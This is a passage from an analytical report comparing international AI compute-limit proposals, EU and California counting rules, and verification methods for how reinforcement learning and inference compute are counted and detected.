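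In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten compared the thresholds in eight proposals. By their count, four set thresholds, while the other four concentrate on verification and leave the threshold undecided. Only the agreement by Scher and colleagues has a FLOP limit specific to post-training. In their table, *A Narrow Path* also regulates post-training, but through a capability-based licence with no FLOP figure. The table has rows for total training compute, post-training compute and processing speed, but none for the amount of inference.

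One of the four thresholds is doubtful. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues sets a strict ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, but that paper leaves the number to a governing body and mentions 10^25 only as an example. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so he may be reporting what the group intended. Going by the text alone, three of the eight proposals set a threshold of their own.

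The survey can't show a change over time either. Koopmanschap and Barten chose proposals that describe enforcement or verification in detail, and all eight date from 2024 or 2025. Only one, an August 2024 verification study by Wasil and colleagues, predates o1's release in September 2024, and it sets no thresholds. A better test is to compare what the same authors wrote before and after that release.

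### Aguirre's limit on running models

*Keep the Future Human* is a rewritten version of a paper that Aguirre posted in November 2023. In the abstract of that first version, he already called for hard limits on the computation used to train and run neural networks, so reasoning models weren't his original reason for wanting to limit inference.

Reasoning models may have strengthened one of his arguments from 2025, that the most capable systems depend on heavy computation during inference. This was harder to argue in 2023, when chatbots usually began answering at once and used little computation per question. His other main argument, about human supervision, applies to any fast model, whether or not it reasons at length.

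### From the 2023 compute cap to *A Narrow Path*

Miotti's proposals changed more than Aguirre's. *A Narrow Path* keeps a compute cap like the one in his 2023 treaty with Wasil and adds a speed limit and a licence for modified models.

Only the timing links these additions to reasoning models, and the link is weak. *A Narrow Path* came out in October 2024, within weeks of o1's preview, so ControlAI had probably settled most of the plan before it could learn much from the new model. The April 2025 edition, from which Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures, came out about three months after DeepSeek-R1, which left more time to respond. However, ControlAI is not known to have cited either model as the reason for a provision.

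The compute threshold at which regulation begins also rose ten-thousandfold, from 10^21 FLOP in the 2023 treaty to 10^25 in *A Narrow Path*. This is unexpected, because drafters who thought that RL could make a fairly small model dangerous would normally lower the threshold.

The Application Licence might make up for this because it depends on capability, so it suits reasoning models. But it applies equally to models that improve through ordinary fine-tuning, which was common well before o1, so this fit isn't evidence that the licence was written with reasoning models in mind.

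### MIRI's separate limit for post-training

MIRI's texts contain the clearest change in what counts as training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a verification study by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, first appeared in November 2024 and used thresholds on pre-training compute as its proxy. The June 2025 edition, issued five months after R1's release, still did. By September, the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty counted as training every process that optimises a model's parameters, and it had a separate limit for post-training.

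This looks like a response to RL, but the two texts have different purposes. The study needed an example rule to examine ways of checking compliance, while the treaty had to specify what states would prohibit, so a simple proxy is much less of a problem in the study.

MIRI says it set a separate limit on post-training because states can't recall powerful models already in circulation. That reason would have applied even without o1. In July 2024 Meta published the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 38 times the training ceiling MIRI later proposed. A treaty written that summer would have needed some rule for further training of that model.

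In a later post on its thresholds, MIRI again gives other reasons. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, and current models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities, such as doing AI research on their own. MIRI therefore prefers a cautious limit. It describes its figures as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP would not be enough with the algorithms and data available before the agreement, and that 10^22 would not be enough even with methods developed illegally afterwards.

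MIRI uses reasoning models in this explanation only to show how large its ceiling is. It notes that the ceiling is a little below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Both are reasoning models, but MIRI attaches no significance to that.

The post describes a forecasting problem that RL makes worse. Scaling laws relate pre-training compute to how accurately a model predicts text, and MIRI points out that they assume fixed algorithms and data quality. It is also difficult to infer from better text prediction which real-world abilities a model will have. Forecasts based on these laws leave out RL compute. MIRI's ceiling still covers RL, so negotiators would have even less evidence for setting the post-training limit than for setting the limit on new models.

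MIRI also allowed for a delay of one or two years before the agreement took effect. At the rate of algorithmic progress it cites, after two years 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. MIRI added that recent progress appeared to be much faster.

A reader of the post thought superintelligence might be possible with only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in just over a day. No government could realistically enforce a limit that low, so the reader wanted a plan that didn't depend on one. The same objection applies to the lower post-training limit if RL becomes efficient enough.

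### Changes between MIRI's drafts

The November 2025 agreement tightened the rules on post-training by adding a list of approved techniques for runs above 10^22 FLOP. The stated concern is again new algorithms. MIRI explains that monitored runs could use algorithms that existed before the agreement, but not ones developed afterward. If the technical body followed this explanation, the list would include the RL methods that DeepSeek published with R1 and exclude later improvements in RL. Developers could then use the R1 methods in post-training runs of up to 10^23 FLOP.

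The first text applied the list to runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, while a later revision applies it to all runs above 10^22 FLOP. This affects projects with an exemption from the ceiling. For example, a supervised medical project that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have been outside the list under the first wording but is covered by the second.

The revision did not change the definitions that matter most for reasoning models. Both versions define a training run and post-training in the same words, and both exclude prompting from the methods used to create frontier models.

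### The memory limit added in April 2026

The largest later change concerns the hardware that people may keep without inspection. The agreement MIRI published in November 2025 defined a covered cluster by computing speed alone, with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (9 April 2026) announced an additional limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

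The reason was distributed training, in which many small sites each process different data and combine the results over the internet. The agreement already prohibited this, but inspectors would have found it hard to prove. A developer could hide thousands of chips in groups just below the reporting limit, and if inspectors found one group, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

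The original rule limited only speed, so it favoured developers who collected slow chips with plenty of memory. More memory lets a site train a larger model or a larger part of one. NVIDIA's A100, an older chip, performs about 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, less than a third of an H100's speed, but can have the same 80 gigabytes of memory. The first definition allowed a site to keep 50 A100s, with 4,000 gigabytes in total, while the new one allows 16.

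MIRI estimates that the change would force a secret project to use five times as many sites and would nearly double its cost. The project would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, which would give whistleblowers and inspectors more chances to expose it. These estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried, and MIRI announced them before publishing the full research report.

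The announcement does not mention reasoning models, although the new limit would affect them. Generating a long chain of reasoning requires storing intermediate results for every earlier token, so memory limits how many long answers a site can produce at once. With V3's parameters stored at 8 bits each, 50 A100s would have about 3,300 gigabytes left for these results, and 16 would have about 600. RL rollouts would be restricted in the same way. These seem to be side effects, since MIRI designed the limit to make hidden training networks larger and easier to find.

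### What MIRI says about OpenAI's o-series

Scher and colleagues discuss inference scaling, which means using more computation at inference to get better results, in answer to the objection that their agreement relies too heavily on AI continuing to need large amounts of compute to improve. They accept that this may be changing, and cite OpenAI's o-series, which began with o1, as an early sign. They think the agreement would probably be sufficient if states adopted it soon, but that waiting could make it less effective.

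The training thresholds do not count the extra computation that reasoning models use when they reason for longer. Scher and colleagues did not propose a limit on inference because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing models, and they describe controls on inference as more invasive than their current framework.

Scher and colleagues also considered a stricter plan that would decommission existing AI chips and their supply chain. A country that later broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild its capacity. This would protect against inference scaling as well as training, since nobody would have the chips for either. They chose the more permissive plan as a compromise between cost and safety. They cite the o-series as a reason to act soon but do not connect it to any particular threshold.

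### Provisions that stayed the same

Some drafts hardly changed. Al Ramiah and colleagues published their paper five months after R1 and revised it that September, but still proposed a single ceiling on training compute. Scholefield and colleagues also proposed a single threshold, and left any response to RL or inference to the safety institutes.

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten were still writing in general terms about two trends that make compute thresholds harder to enforce. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, while better hardware and training methods that need less bandwidth let developers use smaller or more scattered facilities. RL could contribute to the first trend, but they do not treat RL or inference scaling as a separate problem.

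The proposals that explicitly count RL rollouts came from other authors in November 2026, more than two years after o1 was released. Even then, their main concern was the automation of AI research.

MIRI's three FLOP figures were the same in May 2026 as in September 2025. The agreement by Scher and colleagues was published in conference proceedings on 15 July 2026 with its original abstract, which describes the proposal as technically sufficient "if implemented today".

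## Whether a limit on training compute captures reinforcement learning

MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training could allow more than three times as much reinforcement learning under one counting rule as under another. A rule has to specify how to treat the compute used for rollouts, the models that score them, abandoned runs and training data written by other models. Most of the drafts leave these points open, but the European Union and California have had to address some of them in law.

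### How the counting rule changes the limit

Suppose a developer applies RL to a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters. Updating the model on one token takes 6 × 37 × 10^9 FLOP. If only updates count, the limit allows:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 450 billion tokens

Generating each token takes another 2 × 37 × 10^9 FLOP. If that counts too, the limit allows:

10^23 ÷ (8 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 340 billion tokens

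At 10,000 tokens per rollout, the developer could train on about 45 million rollouts under the narrower rule and 34 million under the wider one. The gap widens if a second model of the same size grades every rollout, or if the developer discards three rollouts out of four before the update:

| What counts | FLOP per token trained on | Tokens allowed by 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 6N | 450 billion |
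| Updates and rollouts | 8N | 340 billion |
| Updates, rollouts and grading | 10N | 270 billion |
| Updates and rollouts, three in four discarded | 14N | 190 billion |
| Updates, rollouts and grading, three in four discarded | 22N | 120 billion |

Grading takes almost no compute when a simple program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics. But some RL methods also train a value function, a model that predicts how well an attempt will turn out. Training one as large as the main model would add another 6N per token. DeepSeek avoided this for V3 by using GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, GRPO also reduced memory use and sped up training.

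Whether a rule counts abandoned runs can matter more than any of these. If a developer spends 9 × 10^22 FLOP on a run, finds a fault and starts again from the original model, counting the failed run leaves only a tenth of the limit for the second attempt. But if failed runs don't count, the developer can make any number of attempts and keep the best.

Scher and colleagues include RL in their definition of a training run, but do not specify whether rollouts or scoring models count. Whether rollouts count depends on whether optimising the parameters refers to the whole RL process or only to the update. The definition covers some abandoned runs, because it includes large hyperparameter searches, in which most of the trial models are never used. It does not specify whether other abandoned runs count.

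### DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4

DeepSeek published the chip time for its reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason through RL alone, on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours. R1 took about 80 hours on the same number of chips, and preparing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly a twentieth of the chip time for V3's pre-training.

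Converting hours to FLOP requires the chips' speed and utilisation. The H800 differs from the H100 mainly in its slower links to other chips, so the following figures use the H100's 16-bit speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s:

| Utilisation | R1-Zero | R1 and its fine-tuning data | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 5.3 × 10^22 |
| 30% | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.9 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
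| 50% | 1.8 × 10^23 | 8.2 × 10^22 | 2.6 × 10^23 |

The combined total exceeds MIRI's limit if utilisation is above about 19 per cent. Utilisation is often low while a model generates text, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. So it is uncertain whether the whole project would have broken the limit, even though DeepSeek published its chip-hours.

The answer also depends on whether R1-Zero's training counts towards R1's total. R1 alone stays under 10^23 FLOP at any utilisation below about 60 per cent. An inspector could count R1-Zero's training as well, because DeepSeek used some of R1-Zero's answers to prepare R1's first training examples, but DeepSeek could call R1-Zero a separate model with its own allowance. Neither figure includes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on older A100 chips.

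A cruder estimate of R1's post-training compute is much higher. Scher and colleagues take R1's total, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used in AI. Subtracting V3's 3.3 × 10^24 leaves about 7 × 10^23 for post-training, seven times MIRI's limit. But DeepSeek's published GPU hours come to at most 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP at full 16-bit speed. Rounding could explain much of the difference, and 8-bit arithmetic would raise the maximum. Subtracting one rounded total from another is a poor test of compliance when post-training is a small part of both.

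RL apparently made up a far larger share of the training of Grok 4, which xAI released six months after R1. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for RL as for pre-training. He estimates that post-training took about 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. This figure is approximate and second-hand, but a tenth of it would still be 100 times the limit. For a model like Grok 4, a ceiling that covered only pre-training would miss about half of the training compute.

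### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Ord also notes that Grok 4 does not seem to have improved much for all this RL, and suggests that RL may be extremely inefficient for the most capable models. Two studies have measured how performance rises with RL compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve, in which gains are slow at first, then rapid, and finally level off. Pre-training studies typically use a power law instead. The curve has the form:

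R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of compute, R₀ is its share before RL, and A is the share it approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

If B = 1, a developer who uses ten times C_mid gets 91 per cent of the possible gain, and one who uses a tenth of C_mid gets 9 per cent. If C_mid for some method were 10^22 FLOP, MIRI's post-training limit would prevent very little of that gain. If it were 10^24, the same limit would prevent most of it. Negotiators would need to know C_mid for the methods then in use, and a better method would have a different curve.

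The researchers measured performance on 1,000 problems held back from the training set but similar to it, so the curve does not show how far RL improves a model's other abilities. Most of their fits begin at about 1,500 GPU-hours. In that time, chips as fast as an H100 running at half their peak speed would perform about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the 10^22 at which MIRI's monitoring would begin. Developers could therefore do a good deal of this kind of research without reporting a run.

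*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) describes RL on Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, using mathematics problems alone or mathematics and programming together. An S-shaped curve, which levels off, fitted the results well, but so did a curve that rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute and never levels off. A good S-curve fit over the tested range is therefore weak evidence that more RL would stop helping.

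The researchers also found that each training step took more GPU-hours as the model's rollouts grew longer. MIRI's agreement requires developers to estimate a run's total FLOP in advance, and this growth could make their estimates too low. If rollouts averaged 5,000 tokens at the start and rose steadily to 15,000, an estimate based on the first steps would be only about half the true total, and a developer could exceed the limit unintentionally.

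### The European Commission's counting rules

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain in some detail what counts towards the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Developers should generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the inference that produces private synthetic data, even if they discard most of that data. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. An RL rollout is also text that a model generates for training, so the same rule appears to cover it. Ord likewise reads the Act as counting inference during training.

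The Commission lets developers leave out several other kinds of compute:

- training reward models and value functions;
- training the teacher model used in distillation;
- evaluations that do not improve the model;
- experiments that help only through what people learn from them;
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

The last exception could create a loophole. In the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter student, V3 wrote ten answers for every one the developer kept, which took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule, the developer would have to count all of this compute if the answers stayed private, but might be able to leave out most or all of it by publishing them before training. The Commission made the exception because nobody may be able to tell such data from other public text.

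Similarly, under the rule on teachers, V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP count towards a new model if a developer trains V3's parameters further, but not if the developer trains a separate model on V3's answers. The student that learned from 800,000 of V3's answers would have a total of about 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, including its own pre-training. Under Aguirre's accounting, its total would be about 40 times as large.

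Leaving out the teacher's training avoids a difficult calculation. The review of DeepSeek's models reports that the company fine-tuned V3 on about 1.5 million examples, written partly by models derived from internal versions of R1. The published R1 began from V3's pre-trained parameters. If the internal versions did too, adding the teachers' compute to V3's would count the same pre-training twice, unless the rule counted shared computation only once.

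The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. This seems reasonable for a threshold that triggers extra duties, but it would weaken a prohibition. A developer that used 1.04 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over MIRI's post-training limit, could report 8 × 10^22, which is below it. The tolerance is almost as large as the increase from counting rollouts, which is a third when the developer keeps every one.

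### The one-third rule for modified models

The Commission set a separate test for when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider, the company responsible for a model under the Act. The modifier normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold.

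The Commission explains that training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A fixed limit would therefore be stricter for large models, and the relative test is meant to treat large and small models equally. MIRI's limit is fixed, so it allows smaller models to train on more tokens. For a model with 7 billion active parameters, 10^23 FLOP of RL covers about 1.8 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as for V3.

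For V3, a third of the pre-training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, 11 times MIRI's limit. Turning V3 into R1 took well under a third, so another company that had done the same work would not have become a provider under this test. A company that gave somebody else's model as much RL, relative to its pre-training, as Grok 4 reportedly received would easily have exceeded the threshold. The Commission thought in 2025 that few modifications would qualify, and described the rule as mainly for the future.

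The test also defines training compute more narrowly for models that do not pose systemic risk, including only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. Whether a rollout contributes directly is debatable, so a company applying RL to V3 could argue that its rollouts do not count toward the third.

Successive modifications can also escape the test. Suppose five companies modify V3 in turn, each adding 30 per cent to the total compute of the model it receives. The final model has 3.7 times V3's original compute, or about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. If the regulator compares each modification with the model the company received, none of the five meets the test. The Commission calls the test indicative and can still designate a model as posing systemic risk, but a treaty that relied on the number alone would miss these modifications.

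### California's definition

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations, and it counts those used in later fine-tuning, RL and any other material modification by the developer. A company therefore cannot stay below the threshold by dividing its work into several runs. The law counts both integer and floating-point operations, so switching a model to integer arithmetic would not reduce the total.

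SB 53 does not specify which parts of an RL run count. "Computing for" RL most naturally includes rollouts and grading, since RL requires both. It is less clear whether the phrase covers generating synthetic data, training a teacher model, or a run the developer abandoned. If xAI used about 10^26 FLOP to pre-train Grok 4 and as much again on RL, pre-training alone would put the model at the threshold, and RL would bring the total to about twice that.

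SB 53 is less clear when a second company does the fine-tuning. Suppose one developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, enough to make it a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. A court could conclude that the model has no frontier developer.

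From January 2027, California's Department of Technology has to review these definitions every year. Among other things, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Counting every rollout would make both harder, because rollout length can change a lot during a run.

### Applying these rules to the drafts

The two laws answer different questions that the drafts leave open:

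| Computation | European Commission, for systemic risk | SB 53 | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates | Count | Count | Count |
| Rollouts | Appear to count, even if discarded | Probably count | Not specified |
| Training a scoring model | Need not count | Not specified | Not specified |
| Failed experiments | Need not count | Not specified | Count within a large hyperparameter search |
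| Private synthetic data | Counts | Not specified | Not specified |
| Teacher's training | Need not count | Not specified | Does not count |
| Earlier training of the same model | Counts | Counts | Separate run |

California's wording would help most with the earlier drafts, whose terms "development" and "training run" leave unclear whether later RL counts toward the limit. One sentence naming fine-tuning, RL and other material modifications would largely remove that ambiguity. The same sentence could also give the safety institutes in Scholefield and colleagues' treaty a common starting point, though they would still have to agree on the details of RL.

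SB 53's wording would need a change before it could close the gap that MIRI's draft leaves for successive training runs. SB 53 counts later training toward the original run's total. Under MIRI's limit, that would prohibit all further training of V3, so MIRI's count would have to start from zero when the agreement took effect.

For synthetic data, MIRI could adopt the Commission's rule without the exception for public data. For the student model whose teacher wrote ten answers for every one kept, the compute counted would rise from 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which needs no report, to about 1.6 × 10^23, which is prohibited. A developer buying answers from another company would need to know how many that company had discarded, so the seller would have to keep records too.

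Neither law counts a teacher model's own training the way Aguirre proposes. If MIRI's agreement adopted his rule, any student of V3 would start with V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP counted toward its total, which already exceeds the ceiling. That would ban learning from V3, including fine-tuning a small model on a few thousand of its answers. MIRI could get a more moderate result by counting the generated answers and using its list of approved techniques to control distillation.

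Scoring models create a smaller gap, but the Commission's exemption for them would be risky in a treaty. A developer could use a lot of compute to train a reward model, then use that model to guide an RL run that takes much less. Counting the reward model's training compute toward the RL run would remove this incentive if the model serves only that run. A grader shared by many projects could have its own total. Failed experiments are harder to assign to a particular model, but Dean and Larsen's research budget handles them more easily because it covers all of the company's work.

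### Ord's argument about inference scaling

Better accounting would answer only part of Ord's case against relying on training compute. He first made this case in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which he submitted in February 2025. He wrote in the abstract that rapid growth in inference after release would "derail" governance based on training thresholds. By October he had softened "derail" to "potentially undermine".

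Ord separates inference during training from inference after release. He thinks developers might use inference during training in a repeated cycle, where they give a model extra time to produce better answers and then train a new version to match them without the extra time. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. For each move, it called its neural network thousands of times to search through possible continuations, then trained the network to choose the moves the search had found. After 40 days, its rating with search was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, the final network still scored 3,055, about the level of a professional.

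A limit that counted only parameter updates would miss nearly all the compute in such a process. If the network evaluates 1,000 positions for every one it trains on, inference takes 2,000N FLOP and the update takes 6N, so 99.7 per cent of the compute is inference. A rule that includes rollouts and discarded data would count this compute. Ord is unsure whether the method would work for language models, and noted in October 2025 that no company was known to have used it successfully for them.

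Counting training compute more carefully would still leave out the compute used for inference after release. Ord cites an Epoch AI study by Villalobos and Atkinson, who found that using 10 times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. He gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27. Such a model would be at MIRI's ceiling for new models but perform like one at Aguirre's ceiling.

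The extra inference would be practical for a few important tasks. For a 10,000-token answer from V3, 10,000 times the usual inference is about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 running at full speed could complete in about two hours. But the example depends on performance continuing to rise with more inference. Ord acknowledges that current techniques often reach a plateau that no amount of extra inference can overcome, although companies have been finding ways to raise it. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

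He therefore does not conclude that governments should abandon compute thresholds. Models trained with more compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. This is a good argument for using a threshold to select the leading models for scrutiny. It is a weaker argument for a ban based on a fixed level of danger, because a model below the threshold could reach that level through extra inference, even if larger models remained more capable.

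The Commission and MIRI defend compute mainly as the best measure available. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" but values having one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It also says it may change its approach as technology develops. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but think nobody can confidently predict them before training.

Ord suggests testing models with a large inference budget, or adding a second, lower threshold. A law could cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and models above 10^24 whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference compute. This rule would cover R1 but probably not V3, although they share the same pre-training. Regulators would need a test for when post-training has prepared a model to reason at length, and Ord concedes that this would make the threshold less clear-cut, when clarity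 is what makes compute thresholds useful.

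## Whether inspectors can tell reinforcement learning from inference

A rule that counts reinforcement learning rollouts towards a training limit only works if inspectors can distinguish them from answers to customers, and chips generate both in the same way. Five studies since 2023 have examined how states could check compliance with rules on AI computation, but most set out to detect large training runs in general, not reinforcement learning in particular.

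### What the studies set out to check

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asks how a government could verify that nobody had used large numbers of specialised chips for a prohibited training run. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) A run could be prohibited because of its total compute, its training data or the share of its steps that use reinforcement learning. Shavit leaves out deployment and small-scale training, including small fine-tuning runs, because controlling them through hardware would mean monitoring people's personal computers.

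*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. It leaves unauthorised inference to future work, but suggests that licences built into the hardware might detect it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a pre-training limit only as an example, and Scher and Thiergart say that countries may later need to focus on post-training or inference. They consider inference hard to monitor because inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model. They suggest keeping the parameters inside a few well-guarded data centres and watching those closely.

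A 2025 study by Harack and colleagues, for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also proposes limiting bandwidth and placing monitoring equipment on and around the chips. It does not propose re-running declared work, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers both development and deployment. It proposes that inspectors establish which models, data and code the chips used, and whether the trained models and their outputs were produced as the operator claims. This suits RL better than a test for whether chips are training a model, since an inspector who knew where a set of answers came from and where they went could apply almost any counting rule. But the study is limited to uses of thousands of chips for several months. Even 1,000 H100s running for two months at half their rated speed would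 perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 26 times MIRI's limit for one post-training run.

### Why reinforcement learning is the hard case

Ordinary pre-training is easy to recognise because groups of chips exchange updates with each other. Scher and Thiergart calculate that when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, each group had to send and receive about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds.

RL needs much less communication between the chips that generate rollouts and those that update the model. At 50 tokens a second, a 10,000-token rollout takes 200 seconds to generate, so the generating chips can run more than 30 times as long as Llama's did without exchanging parameters. They send back only text, and a batch of 512 such rollouts is about 11 megabytes, even at the high figure of 17 bits per token that Scher and Thiergart assume.

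Generation can also take up a larger share of chip time than of FLOP, because chips usually run further below their rated speed during inference than during training. If chips ran at 20 per cent of their rated speed while generating and 40 per cent while updating, as in an illustration by Scher and Thiergart, generation would take 40 per cent of the chip time in the earlier example where the developer kept every rollout (25 per cent of the FLOP), and 73 per cent where the developer kept one in four (57 per cent of the FLOP). Most of the chips in an RL run could therefore look as if they were serving customers most of the time.

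In their 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart estimate how feasible the main verification methods are and how long they would take to develop.

| Method | What the inspector receives | What the inspector learns | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting bandwidth | A view of the cables and switches | Whether separate groups of chips could train together | High feasibility, under 2 years |
| Measuring power and traffic | Sensor readings, with temporary access to code | Whether chips behave as they did during approved work | High feasibility, under 2 years |
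| Re-running a sample | Records of each job and saved copies of the model | Whether a job happened as declared | Medium feasibility, 1 to 5 years |
| Secure hardware on or beside the chip | Signed reports of the chip's activity | Which program and model the chip ran | Medium feasibility, 2 to 5 years |

### Limiting bandwidth between chips

MIRI's Article VII would let inspectors slow the links between groups of chips, and Scher and Thiergart work out how slow those links would need to be. They take groups of 128 H100s, with fast connections inside each group, and compare the traffic that training and inference would need:

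- Training Llama 3.1 405B in the ordinary way takes 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.
- Inference with the same model takes at most about 85 kilobytes per second, because only tokens enter and leave the group.
- Newer methods might reduce the training traffic by a factor of 10,000, to about 13 megabytes per second, by combining results 100 times less often and compressing them 100-fold.

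One suggested limit is 125 kilobytes per second, or one megabit per second. This is enough for text inference but would make even the reduced training traffic take about 100 times as long. A developer could try to reduce the traffic further by giving each group a few layers of one very deep model, but in the proposal's example, the limit would then hold training to 12.5 tokens per second, compared with about 2.6 million for Llama.

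Inspectors would check the switches and cables with cameras and occasional visits, without needing to see any code. Loading Llama's parameters through the slow link would take about 75 days, so operators would occasionally need full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Services that produce images or video might be unable to operate under the limit.

The method works best against runs that need many groups of chips. At half its rated speed, a single group of 128 H100s would take about 19 years to match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and six months to reach MIRI's ceiling for new models. It would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 18 days without exchanging data with another group. Inspectors could require smaller groups, but a group small enough to slow post-training substantially could not run the largest existing models efficiently, if at all. Eight H100s, for example,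 have 640 gigabytes of memory, less than V3's parameters occupy at 8 bits each.

### Reinforcement learning across distant machines

Published experience with RL over ordinary internet connections suggests that RL needs less bandwidth than pre-training, though still more than one megabit per second. In May 2025, Prime Intellect, a company that develops methods for distributed training, released INTELLECT-2, which it made by continuing RL on QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Outside contributors' chips, connected over the internet, generated rollouts, while separate training machines updated the parameters and sent out new copies. Generation continued during the transfers, so the rollouts came from versions of the model that were a few steps old. The finished model scored slightly higher than QwQ-32B in mathematics and programming.

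This shows that the chips generating rollouts do not have to be near the ones that update the model. But training INTELLECT-2 still required distributing its parameters, which take up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Sending them would take 17 minutes over a connection of 500 megabits per second, and almost six days under the proposed limit.

A developer might not need to send every parameter in full. Scher and Thiergart cite a fine-tuning experiment that compressed the exchanged results 117-fold without reducing performance. If equally strong compression worked for RL updates, sending a new version of a 32-billion-parameter model under the bandwidth limit would take about 73 minutes. A developer that used RL to train only a small set of added parameters would need to send even less data.

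Opening the fast link every 48 hours is also a problem because a group could use it to receive a newly trained version of the model as well as to start a customer service. Between openings, a group generating at the rate Scher and Thiergart assume for Llama could write about 138,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens, enough for 270 steps of 512 rollouts. If the training machines used rollouts as fast as the group generated them, the last ones would come from a model 270 steps out of date. INTELLECT-2 does not show that RL works well with rollouts that old, so the 48-hour limit might still slow a run considerably.

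Scher and Thiergart acknowledge a related weakness. Bandwidth limits might stop being effective if generating synthetic data came to account for most of the cost of training, because they would not restrict that work. The same applies to rollouts.

### Measuring power and network traffic

Inspectors can also measure chips' activity from outside. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a data centre's FLOP from its energy use, which could show that the site was larger than its operator had declared. They think such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations, and that finding a particular training run may require more precise ones.

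More detailed readings can separate ordinary training from inference, because the two differ in power use, network traffic and how fully they occupy the chips. But Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise many of these differences at an acceptable cost, such as making training 20 per cent slower. They propose using measurements from the facility itself to make this harder:

1. The operator runs an approved job, such as serving a particular model, while an inspector reads the code.
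2. Sensors record the chips' power use and network activity.
3. Software learns the pattern, or signature, of the approved job.
4. Inspectors then rely on the sensors and ask to see the code again only if the pattern changes.

Researchers have classified computing jobs from such measurements with some success, but not when the operator was trying to deceive them.

A signature also reveals little about what the model is writing. Scher and Thiergart expect a model's signature to look very similar whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means rollouts would probably match the signature of ordinary service. The sensors would have a better chance of detecting the updates. If the same chips alternated between generating and updating, their power use would change with each step. If separate chips did the updates, only those chips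 would look unusual.

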